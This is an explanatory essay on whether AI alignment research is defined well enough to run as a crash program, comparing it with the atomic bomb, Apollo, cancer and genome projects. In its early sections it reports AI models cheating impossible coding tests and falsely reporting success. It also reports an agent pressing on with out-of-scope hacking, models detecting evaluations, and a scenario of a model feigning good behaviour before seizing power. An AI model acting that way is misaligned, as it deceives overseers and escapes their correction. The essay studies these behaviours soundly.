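# Is Alignment Research Well Enough Defined to Be Centrally Directed?

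## What does it mean to direct research centrally, and when is a target well-posed?

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims they are meant to pursue. Roytburg and Miller (2025) observe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that researchers in AI safety and researchers in AI ethics disagree about which aims those are. Some researchers and policymakers want a crash program for alignment, with a set goal, a deadline and a central budget, and they often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others reply that nobody can yet say what such a program should deliver. The two sides disagree largely about what a research goal must be like before one body can direct work toward it.

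### Why a model may learn the wrong thing

Developers train modern AI models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this training. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between its internal units whenever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. Methods include further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some outputs and penalises others. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether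 code passes its tests.

Training adjusts a model according to a score rather than the intended aim itself. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property that matters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes two ways the proxy and the aim can diverge. In reward hacking, the model earns a high score by a route its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. For instance, if an assistant's training questions all came from people with correct opinions, it might learn to agree with the person asking rather than to be accurate, and nobody would notice until someone with a wrong opinion asked.

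Milder versions are common. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own tests of two models from April 2026 on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are a harsh setting, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but they show what a model may have learned from a score that rewards the appearance of success.

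All this matters more as models act on their own. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent may have acted on a mistake before anyone looks, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack fell outside the intended scope of its work, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Some researchers expect far worse from more capable systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews their scenarios, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that a model could behave well in training to win trust, then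 seize power once deployed.

### Central direction and its degrees

Research is centrally directed when one body sets the objective, divides the work, allocates people and money, fixes the deadline, and judges whether the researchers have delivered. A body can have only some of these powers, or limited forms of them, so central direction comes in degrees.

A shared list of priorities is one of the weaker forms of central direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international document, sorts the field into areas such as assessing risk, specifying what a system is for, and verifying that it works as specified. Such a list may influence what people choose to study, but it doesn't assign work to anyone. A grant call with a list of topics provides more direction because the funder also allocates money. Applicants still define their own problems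 and divide the work among themselves, and the end of the grant is a deadline for spending the money, not for solving a problem. A funder who pays by milestone has more control because it specifies what each team must show by what date and drops the teams that fall short.

A crash program is central direction with a large budget and a short deadline. OpenAI announced one in 2023, called Superalignment. According to the commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the company committed a new team and 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, within four years. The commentary welcomed the commitment but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Other proposals would work on a national or international scale. *A+AI* (2024) calls for a crash project under international control with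 thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, and compares this with the Manhattan Project, which had about 40,500 people at its peak, excluding construction workers. The project's possible goals include both better watermarks for AI-generated content and the alignment of AI agents. These are very different research targets, because an engineer can say fairly exactly what a better watermark would do, and it is harder to say this for alignment.

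*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single body in charge of both building artificial general intelligence and doing the alignment research. The power to judge matters most in this proposal. The project would set clear metrics for problems such as deception and reward hacking, use them to estimate whether it was on track to align its systems in time, and halt development if it was not.

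Choosing a good objective matters more when central direction is stronger. A grant call on a badly chosen topic wastes a few grants, and some applicants will quietly work on something better. A crash program puts everyone on the same objective at once, so a bad choice misdirects all of their work.

### Well-posed and ill-structured problems

The idea of a well-posed problem comes from mathematics. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave three conditions: a solution exists, it is unique, and it varies continuously with the inputs, so that a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the solution.

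Heat flow shows why the third condition matters. Predicting how a known pattern of temperatures will evolve along a thin rod, with both ends held at zero degrees, is a well-posed problem. In suitable units, a pattern with *n* humps along the rod shrinks by a factor of *e*^(*n*²*t*) after time *t*, so errors in the starting data shrink too. But when we try to recover the earlier temperatures from the later ones, errors grow by the same factor. With five humps and one unit of time, that factor is *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion, so a measurement error of a billionth of a degree becomes an error of 72 degrees. Even if a unique answer exists, real thermometers are not accurate enough to recover it.

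Hadamard's conditions apply to problems already written as equations, and most research goals are far from being stated that precisely. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, addressed these less precise problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a mechanical way to apply it. The next three require that the solver can represent the start, the goal, the possible moves and any relevant knowledge within a defined space of possibilities. The fifth is that the solver has an accurate picture of what actions do, if the problem involves acting on the world. The sixth is that all this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

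Hardly any problem passes this test. Even in chess, the "best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score instead. This is the problem with proxies again, since the highest-scoring move can be far from the winning one. Designing a house is worse, because the architect starts without a definite test for a good design. Most of the requirements emerge during the work. Choosing a heating system, for example, raises questions about fuel, insulation and the coldest night of the year.

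Simon's most useful example for central direction is an account he quotes from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The naval chiefs set the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Specialists in engines, ordnance, torpedoes and signals, eventually from some fourteen departments, then worked on their own parts. When their requirements conflicted, they met to find the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value. Each expert's task was fairly well structured, but Simon judged that the design process as a whole met none of his criteria for a well-structured problem. Even so, the Admiralty could direct it from the centre. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that problems become well structured only as people prepare them for solution.

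So an ill-structured goal does not rule out central direction. But the people planning the battleship all knew what it was for, and could tell roughly how much a knot of speed was worth against an inch of armour. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that social policy lacks this common ground. It calls social policy problems "wicked", as opposed to the "tame" problems of science, because nobody can describe them definitively and a plural society has no undisputed public good to measure answers against. Rittel and Webber think some problems will never acquire the structure that Simon says can emerge as the work goes on.

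Alignment researchers have their own version of the distinction. In 2024 Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the Superalignment team, wrote about crisp and fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues define a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, as one with clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still check the work on some fuzzy tasks. Few people could write an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, for example, but they recognise buses easily. The difficult cases are the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research depends on many of them.

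Experienced researchers only partly agree on which research proposals are better. Anthropic published a benchmark called TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Human researchers would match the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The designers looked for cases on which people agree, so agreement on unselected proposals is probably lower. Expert judgement is therefore informative, but competent colleagues would often disagree with the choices of a director who used it to allocate a large budget.

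Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides the work more finely, by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether an exact metric improved. Evaluating normal science and conceptual research takes more judgement. A central body would find number-go-up research easiest to manage, so it would be tempted to choose goals because they are easy to measure.

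### Four conditions for a research target

A research target needs a different standard from an equation. Nobody has to prove in advance that a solution exists, and several solutions are as good as one. The four conditions below are this reference's own yardstick. They borrow from Hadamard and Simon, and no research body has adopted them. A target is well-posed if it meets them to a useful degree:

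1. Success is stated. Someone has written down what would count as reaching the goal, before the work begins.
2. Outsiders can test for it. People who did not do the work, and have no stake in it, can check the result.
3. Passing the test serves the real aim.
4. The work can be divided and recombined. Separate teams can make progress on parts, and the parts add up to the whole.

The first two split Simon's "definite criterion" into a statement and a check, because a central body must often judge work by people who know the subject better than it does. The third loosely resembles Hadamard's continuity, in that a small flaw in the test should not cause a large failure in the world. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues that illustrates such a failure. As they optimised models harder against an imperfect reward, performance on a more trusted measure first improved and then declined.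 The fourth comes from the battleship.

Meeting the four conditions does not make a target feasible. Fermat's Last Theorem was as well-posed as a goal can be, and it took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The conditions are therefore of limited use to the body that sets the deadline.

Research on deception by AI models could aim to lower a particular model's score on a published deception benchmark, a fixed set of situations in which the model has some reason to mislead. It could also aim to ensure that a system more capable than its overseers does not deceive them.

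The benchmark goal easily meets the first condition, since a contract could name the model, the benchmark and the target score. It meets the second if the developer gives outsiders access to the model, because they can then run the same situations and count the results. The work is also easy to divide, since one team can improve the training data while another changes the reward. Rerunning the whole benchmark will then show whether one team's fix has undone the other's.

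This goal is weak on the third condition. A lower score may mean that the model deceives people less, or that it has learned to recognise the benchmark. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts that described evaluation procedures. Afterwards the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, but the gain may reflect knowledge of how tests work rather than any change in how the models would behave outside them. Publishing a benchmark makes the problem worse, since it can end up in the next model's training data. Publication also lets outsiders run the test, so for this goal,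 meeting the second condition makes the third harder to meet.

The goal of ensuring that a more capable system does not deceive anyone is much closer to what people want, but much harder to commission. It meets the first condition only in part. "Deceive" needs a definition, and the proposed ones differ. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as a model's covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. A model that merely exaggerates how much of a task it has finished might not be scheming under that definition, even though it has misled someone. "Ensure" needs a numerical threshold, because no evidence will bring the probability of deception to zero.

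The second condition fails because a direct test would have to give the system a real opportunity to do serious harm and then wait to see what it did. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" because nobody can safely allow the outcome that would settle the question. Overseers less capable than the system may also miss deception that happens in front of them. Researchers must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models.

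This makes the third condition awkward to apply. The goal is more or less the real aim, so reaching it would serve that aim. But the condition concerns the test, and every available test is a proxy whose results may not hold for a more capable system. The condition is unmet until someone can show that a test's results do hold.

As for the fourth, teams can divide up the indirect evidence, but combining it into an overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely it is that a model is safe, is harder. Suppose that ten experiments each have an even chance of missing a deceptive system. If they are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). But suppose that all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, that it has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and that if it is false every experiment misses. The chance that all ten miss is then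 0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰, or slightly more than one in ten. An assessor who did not know about the shared assumption would underestimate that chance by a factor of about a hundred, even if every experiment was competent. Bowkis and colleagues regard such errors as a central danger, because nobody has a full list of the assumptions that a body of research shares.

Most of what an alignment program might actually order lies somewhere between these two goals.

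### The two positions

Supporters of central direction argue that the need is urgent and that parts of the problem are already defined well enough to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that recent experiments could help assess loss of control more concretely by tracking abilities an AI would need first, such as copying itself without help or resisting shutdown. A central project could use such metrics to judge whether it was making progress, and to justify stopping if it was not. Supporters see disagreement about the final goal as a reason to begin carefully. *A+AI* considers Kaushik and Korda's (2023) objection that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means, and replies that the objection is not fatal but that the project should start relatively small. Supporters can also cite Simon's example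 of the battleship, whose designers worked out most of the requirements after they had begun.

Those who call alignment ill-specified argue that it lacks a defined objective, which money cannot directly supply. Großmann separates three difficulties: deciding what a system should be aligned with, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and keeping up as the target changes, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that these add up to a general guarantee. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) makes a related argument about the research process. Africa argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, and that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging whether the precise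 version still captures the concern. If that is right, a director with a large staff and a deadline would have plenty of people to run experiments but few who could say which ones were worth running.

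## What did earlier crash programs know when they began?

Supporters of a crash program for alignment can point to the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, and critics to the American "war on cancer", which began in 1971 and has not cured cancer. Neither these programs nor the Human Genome Project started with all the knowledge they needed. But their leaders lacked different kinds of knowledge, and some had a much better idea than others of how much work remained.

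### The atomic bomb in 1941

In November 1941, a US scientific committee judged an atomic bomb feasible, less than three years after physicists discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Each fission releases more neutrons, which may split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the bomb project's official history, explains that the project depended on one number, *k*, the average number of new neutrons each free neutron produces. If *k* is 1.05, 100 neutrons become 163 after ten generations and more than 1,100 after fifty. If *k* is 0.87, only 25 remain after ten generations and the reaction dies out.

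In the autumn of 1941 Enrico Fermi reported a value of about 0.87 for *k*. His group at Columbia University had stacked graphite into a cube about eight feet on a side, with seven tons of uranium oxide spaced through it, and then built somewhat larger versions. These piles were far too small to sustain a reaction. The group put a neutron source near the bottom, counted neutrons at various points, and compared the counts with those from graphite alone. Using the theory of how neutrons spread through matter, they then calculated *k* for a pile of unlimited size, so they could predict how a large pile would behave from a small, safe experiment. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise *k*, but nobody could be certain of getting it above 1.

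The problem had taken this form only recently. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, an earlier chapter of the same history, physicists could formulate it fairly clearly by the summer of 1940. A neutron could escape, be absorbed by uranium without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission, and a chain reaction needed the fourth process to outweigh the other three. Physicists guessed that finding out whether it did would take a year and $100,000.

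A bomb needed a faster reaction in nearly pure uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The National Academy of Sciences' committee estimated that the critical mass, the smallest amount that would explode, was between 2 and 100 kilograms. The range was wide mainly because nobody had accurately measured how readily uranium-235 captures fast neutrons. The committee expected an explosion equivalent to about 300 tons of TNT per kilogram, and thought an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years. It called the basic prediction "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The Hiroshima bomb later contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and yielded roughly 15,000 tons, or about 230 tons per kilogram.

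Separating the uranium-235 was a much greater worry. It is chemically identical to the common isotope and only about 1% lighter, and nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. By the end of 1941 researchers were pursuing several routes at once:

- Gaseous diffusion forces a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope crosses slightly faster. A plant making a kilogram a day would need about 5,000 stages.
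- Centrifuges spin the same gas. The same output would need about 22,000 of them.
- Electromagnetic separation bends beams of charged atoms by different amounts. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley could collect a microgram an hour in December 1941, a rate at which one kilogram would take more than 100,000 years.
- Thermal diffusion separates isotopes in a liquid by means of a temperature difference.
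- A chain-reacting pile would turn common uranium into plutonium, a new element that chemists could extract by ordinary methods and that should also work in a bomb.

Single diffusion and centrifuge units had already worked in the laboratory about as well as theory predicted, so the estimates of plant size had some basis. The cost estimates were weaker, because engineers had solved almost none of the practical problems. Before the government spent large sums, the committee wanted trial units of both separators and enough uranium-235 to measure the missing constants. The managers dropped the centrifuge after a pilot stage and built plants for the other four routes.

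Smyth judged that by the end of 1941 the general theory of the slow chain reaction was almost completely understood, but the constants and the technology remained uncertain, so the project still involved large gambles. Fermi's group got a pile to sustain a reaction only in December 1942. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from the new reactors would go off too early in the planned gun-like bomb, and the Los Alamos laboratory had to reorganise around a design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. It tested that design in July 1945, three years and eight months after the committee's estimate.

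### Apollo in 1961

President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 that the United States land a man on the Moon and return him safely by the end of the decade. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth six weeks earlier. One American had flown in space, on a fifteen-minute flight that did not reach orbit.

The physics was much older. Newton's laws give the path of a spacecraft, and the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the fuel it needs: Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *u* the speed of the exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the masses before and after the burn. Landing from lunar orbit and returning to it each take about 2 kilometres per second, or 4 in total. With an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, the ratio of masses is *e*^(4/3), or 3.8, so every tonne landed and brought back requires nearly four tonnes in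 lunar orbit.

Engineers could use such calculations to compare plans years before they had the hardware. For example, landing the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home on the Moon was clearly wasteful, so in July 1962 NASA chose to leave them in lunar orbit and send down a small separate lander. This saved much weight, but it required two spacecraft to meet and dock near the Moon, and no crew docked anywhere until 1966.

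Other engineering problems were also open. Some scientists feared that deep dust on the Moon would swallow a lander, until an uncrewed probe showed in 1966 that the surface was firm enough. Combustion in the first-stage engines was unstable and could destroy them in a fraction of a second. Engineers had no theory for preventing this, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until combustion became stable again after every blast. A fire in a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967. Astronauts first landed on the Moon in July 1969.

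Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large New York cancer centre, argued in its *Mission Possible*, as others have, that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, while cancer researchers still do not understand all the basic science. This is fair, although Apollo's engineers also sometimes worked without a theory, as they did on the combustion problem. They could do so because each test quickly produced an unmistakable result.

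### The war on cancer in 1971

The Moon landing encouraged people who wanted a similar effort against cancer. Cook (2010), in *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer*, describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from December 1969 that told President Nixon he could cure the disease. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, Nixon called in January 1971 for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". He signed the National Cancer Act that December. News broadcasts collected by Retro Report put the commitment at more than $1.5 billion over three years.

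Many scientists objected to an all-out effort against cancer. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared it to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Cook takes the remark from Siddhartha Mukherjee's history *The Emperor of All Maladies*, and Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* has the same wording. Spiegelman was not hostile to cancer research, and the campaigners had suggested him for the commission that would plan the effort. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, warned of a "massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity".

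The objection was stronger for some kinds of cancer research than for others. *Political Viruses* (Scheffler 2013) points out that in the late 1960s researchers seemed close to finding a human cancer virus and making a vaccine. They already knew that viruses caused some leukaemias in chickens, mice and rats. So the campaigners had a definite target, and molecular biologists shared some of their enthusiasm.

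The National Cancer Institute had also been directing research centrally for years. *Cancer Crusade*, Richard Rettig's history of the Act, describes a virus program that began in 1964 with $10 million to find out whether viruses cause cancer in people, and how to prevent it. The institute's Carl Baker and Louis Carrese planned it with what they called the "convergence technique", adapted from production scheduling methods. They specified the objectives, compared approaches, divided the program into linked elements and charted the projects, people and equipment needed. With a colleague, Frank Rauscher, they worked out the virus plan in three weeks. They left out a production schedule's tight completion dates because research was too uncertain. By the 1971 budget year the virus program had $31.2 million in contracts.

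The virus program had a stated objective, a division of labour, money and managers with the power to judge, but its planners could not tell how close they were to success because they had no equivalent of *k*. However well they charted the work, they could not infer from a virus found in mice how likely it was that a similar virus caused most human leukaemias.

The institute's older chemotherapy program shows that direction can still achieve something in these conditions. Researchers screened many chemicals for effects on tumours, without a theory of why one might work. According to *Cancer Crusade*, they found effective drugs against fast-growing cancers such as leukaemias and lymphomas, but had far less success with the slow-growing solid tumours that make up most cases. The program also grew faster than its managers could handle. By the late 1950s it had more than 300 outside advisers,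 whose committees spent so long reporting to one another that decisions almost stopped. The institute then removed most of them. In 1965 a government review committee found that a substantial fraction of the contract work was of lower scientific quality and lacked adequate central supervision.

The search for a single cancer virus failed, but it changed biology. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in chickens. Such genes, called oncogenes, can cause cancer without a virus. IrishHealthPro's *Cancer research the winding road to discovery* credits the discovery of oncogenes directly to the institute's funding. The virus contracts also paid for laboratory materials and techniques that AIDS researchers later needed.

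*Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* lists some later successes, including imatinib, a drug for one form of leukaemia; a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer; and treatments that use the immune system. The HPV vaccine partly vindicates the virus hunters, who knew that viruses cause some human cancers but had concentrated on a different family of viruses. After fifty years and more than $100 billion, Vincent DeVita, a sceptic in 1971 who later directed the institute, told AARP that the country was winning. It is hard to know how much credit the Act deserves, because many of these discoveries came from other countries or other budgets, and *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* (2020) attributes part of the fall in death rates to the campaign against smoking. But it seems clear that, over decades, the money paid for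 much of the missing science without producing the cure that the campaigners had promised.

### The Human Genome Project in 1990

The Human Genome Project also began before anyone knew how to finish it, but its planners knew exactly what they would deliver, which was the sequence of about three billion chemical letters in the human genome. They budgeted about $3 billion and fifteen years, and later required no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Any competent laboratory could check the accuracy by reading a stretch again and counting the mistakes.

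The work was also easy to divide. Laboratories could take different chromosomes, break them into overlapping fragments, read the fragments separately, and then use the overlaps to work out how they fitted together.

*The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin 2026, Federation of American Scientists) notes that many researchers criticized the Human Genome Project because the existing method of reading DNA could not be scaled up far enough. The planners therefore made better technology their first goal, and they could say how much better it had to be. The first five-year plan aimed for a cost of 50 cents a letter, at which three billion letters would cost $1.5 billion, or half the budget. A laboratory could measure its progress towards that figure long before anyone had sequenced much of the genome.

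James Watson, who had warned against the cancer program, was the Human Genome Project's first director and resigned in 1992. His successor arrived almost a year later with a revised plan, and the project announced completion in 2003, two years early. That claim depended on the planners' definition of completion, which left out the roughly 8% of the genome that the technology of the time could not read. Other researchers filled in those regions in 2022.

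A precisely defined output did not guarantee the hoped-for benefits. Politicians promised that the genome sequence would transform the treatment of most diseases, but biologists found that it explained much less about disease than those promises implied. The project could still succeed, because its planners had undertaken to deliver the sequence itself.

### Three theories about what can be directed

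The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic argument against central direction in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest in sight of one another, because each new piece changes what the others can do next. If they had to report to a director and wait for instructions, the group could do little more than the director could alone. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results. No central body knows enough to coordinate them, since each scientist can properly judge only fields close to their own.

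The early history of the bomb gives him some support. When Smyth asked the government's Uranium Committee about electromagnetic separation, he heard that others had looked into it and found it impossible. He and Lawrence revived the idea after a chance meeting in October 1941, and the method later produced uranium-235 on a large scale. The cancer program's 300 advisers illustrate what happens when a centre tries to gather all the relevant judgement.

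Polanyi's example about the bomb is less convincing. He recalled that he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, on BBC radio in January 1945, could not think of any practical use for the theory of relativity, only months before the first atomic explosion. He took this to show that nobody can foresee the uses of science. But the Academy's committee had foreseen this use in 1941 and had estimated the bomb's force and date. A director could plan by listening to the people best placed to judge. Polanyi was writing mainly about academic science, where the aim is to discover something unknown. His argument applies much less to Apollo or the later stages of the genome project, where everyone could see what the finished result would look like.

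In 1973, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn proposed the "finalization" thesis, which offers a way to tell when a science can be directed. It divides a science's development into three phases. In the first, researchers explore without an agreed theory. Outsiders can influence what they study, but the work is largely trial and error. In the second, researchers build a central theory, and the gaps in it determine what they should do, so outside goals are mostly a distraction. In the third, the theory is complete for its purpose, and further progress consists of extending it to special cases, which society can choose. For example, the basic equations of fluid flow existed long before anyone wanted a detailed theory of aircraft wings.

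Apollo and the failure of the cancer virus program fit this thesis almost perfectly. The bomb fits only if a science can be mature while still new and incomplete. In 1941 physicists had no satisfactory theory of the forces inside the nucleus, but they could calculate what they needed, which was how neutrons would spread through a pile. The genome project is harder to fit. Biologists in 1990 commonly guessed that people had about 100,000 genes, when the actual number is about 20,000. Their ignorance did not matter, because a machine can read DNA without anyone understanding what it does. Leukaemia drugs are another exception, since researchers found them by screening. The thesis works better as a claim about goals than about whole sciences. A central body can direct work towards a goal if the theory behind that goal is good enough, or if tests are quick and reliable enough for trial and error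 to work.

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asks why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix the schools and poverty of its inner cities. Part of the answer is political, because NASA could reach the Moon without changing how millions of people lived, and few people disputed what counted as getting there. The rest concerns knowledge. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) observes that medicine has conquered many diseases while people have made little progress in how to educate children. A related set of slides, *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, lists the money and talent a field attracts and the strength of its underlying science among the explanations, and contrasts infectious diseases with many cancers.

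Nelson's account explains why the war on cancer went better than Spiegelman might have feared but worse than Nixon hoped. Almost everyone agreed that fewer people should die of cancer, so the political difficulty was mild. But the science was weak and improved slowly, even with heavy spending. Specialists could pursue the goals of the atomic bomb, Apollo and genome projects largely among themselves, so we can learn little from those projects' successes about goals that the public disputes.

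### The moonshot and the Manhattan Project as models in 2026

Mohsin concludes from this history that a successful moonshot has both a clear "what" and a clear "how". Her cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023 after ten years and €1 billion. It had advanced neuroscience but had not produced the simulation, and critics had said from the start that the technology was nowhere near ready. Casadevall and Fang (2016) similarly argue in *Moonshot Science* that a moonshot requires researchers to understand the basic science well enough to concentrate on engineering.

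By Mohsin's own account, the genome project does not quite fit the rule, because its "how" was missing too, though its planners could at least measure the gap in cents per letter. I also question whether the brain project's goal was as clear as she suggests, since a simulation can copy a brain's wiring, electrical activity or behaviour, and each would need a different test. Her essay came out of a conference rather than a systematic study, and she acknowledges that there is little evidence on moonshots specifically. A handful of famous programs cannot establish a rule, especially when people picked them already knowing how they ended.

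In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), political scientist Rebecca Gibbons criticises the use of nuclear analogies in AI policy. She cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She accepts that the comparison has some value, such as warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, but thinks it misdirects policy when governments need time to deal with the dangers. Her examples are about building AI faster, whereas an alignment program would try to make it safe, and evidence that a government can race to build a powerful technology does not show that it can make that technology safe. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also rejects the nuclear comparison and prefers the genome project as a model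 for directing new technology towards public benefit. But its argument is about who should gain from AI, and it does not give alignment research a goal as clearly defined as sequencing the genome.

### Where alignment stands

Alignment has least in common with Apollo. Both can attract money and good engineers, but alignment researchers have no equivalent of the rocket equation for comparing two plans on paper. They also lack tests as clear as Apollo's, in which an engine that exploded on the stand had failed, at least for the systems that worry them most. A model may behave well in a test only because it has detected that it is being tested.

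Alignment research, like the genome project when it began, lacks a method. Funders could try the same remedy and pay for better tools first. But the genome planners knew that their tools had to read three billion letters of DNA, so they knew in advance how to measure progress. Nobody has defined a comparable target for alignment as a whole.

In some ways, alignment research resembles the bomb project more closely than critics allow. In 1941 the physicists had a new science, a rival they feared, and several possible routes to a bomb, with no proof that any would work. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over Fermi, because they can experiment on working AI models every day. But they have no equivalent of the theory that let Fermi predict from a small pile how a large one would behave. A developer can measure how often today's model cheats on an impossible task, but no accepted theory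 predicts from that rate how a much more capable model will behave. A falling rate might therefore mean that success is near, or it might mean very little.

On present evidence, alignment research today most resembles cancer research in 1971. Alignment researchers have useful partial remedies but a weak underlying science, and they run tests on substitutes for the thing they care about, as cancer researchers did when they studied viruses in mice to learn about people. If the match holds, a large alignment program would probably produce valuable discoveries, many of them unplanned, and would probably miss its deadline. Missing the deadline was tolerable for cancer because every improved treatment saved some patients while the research continued. It would be much less tolerable for alignment if a single failure of a very capable AI system could be irreversible, as some alignment researchers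 fear.

The cancer program began with a better way to measure success than alignment research has. Doctors could count deaths, so outsiders could tell whether treatments worked on real patients, and a tumour does not behave differently because it is in a trial, as an AI model might. But alignment, like cancer, may be many problems rather than one. PBS's *If Cancer's Not a War, What Is It* reports the complaint that talk of a war makes cancer sound like a single enemy. Researchers have since learned to treat it as many diseases with different causes, and they made much of their progress on individual diseases.

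## Does "alignment" name one problem?

Some philosophers doubt that alignment is a single problem. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung discuss the call to "solve the alignment problem", a common response to the fear that AI agents may one day take control of human affairs. They argue that people who talk of a solution often treat alignment as binary, a natural kind, mainly technical and scientific, realistically achievable, and clearly operationalizable, meaning researchers can define it in measurable terms. They think each of these assumptions may be false.

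Friederich and Dung also argue that this framing may bias public debate and policy towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. For example, a government that expected a crash program to solve alignment within four years might let companies build systems that would be safe only if the program succeeded on time. But some people who talk about a solution want to go slower. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved" and thinks researchers are nowhere near solving it. So the pressure to move fast probably comes mostly from the belief that a solution is achievable soon, and a crash program with a public deadline would encourage that belief.

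### How aligned is aligned enough?

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it, rather than simply whether it is aligned. A coding assistant that hides 1% of its failures is better than one that hides 30%, but no natural threshold between those rates separates aligned assistants from misaligned ones.

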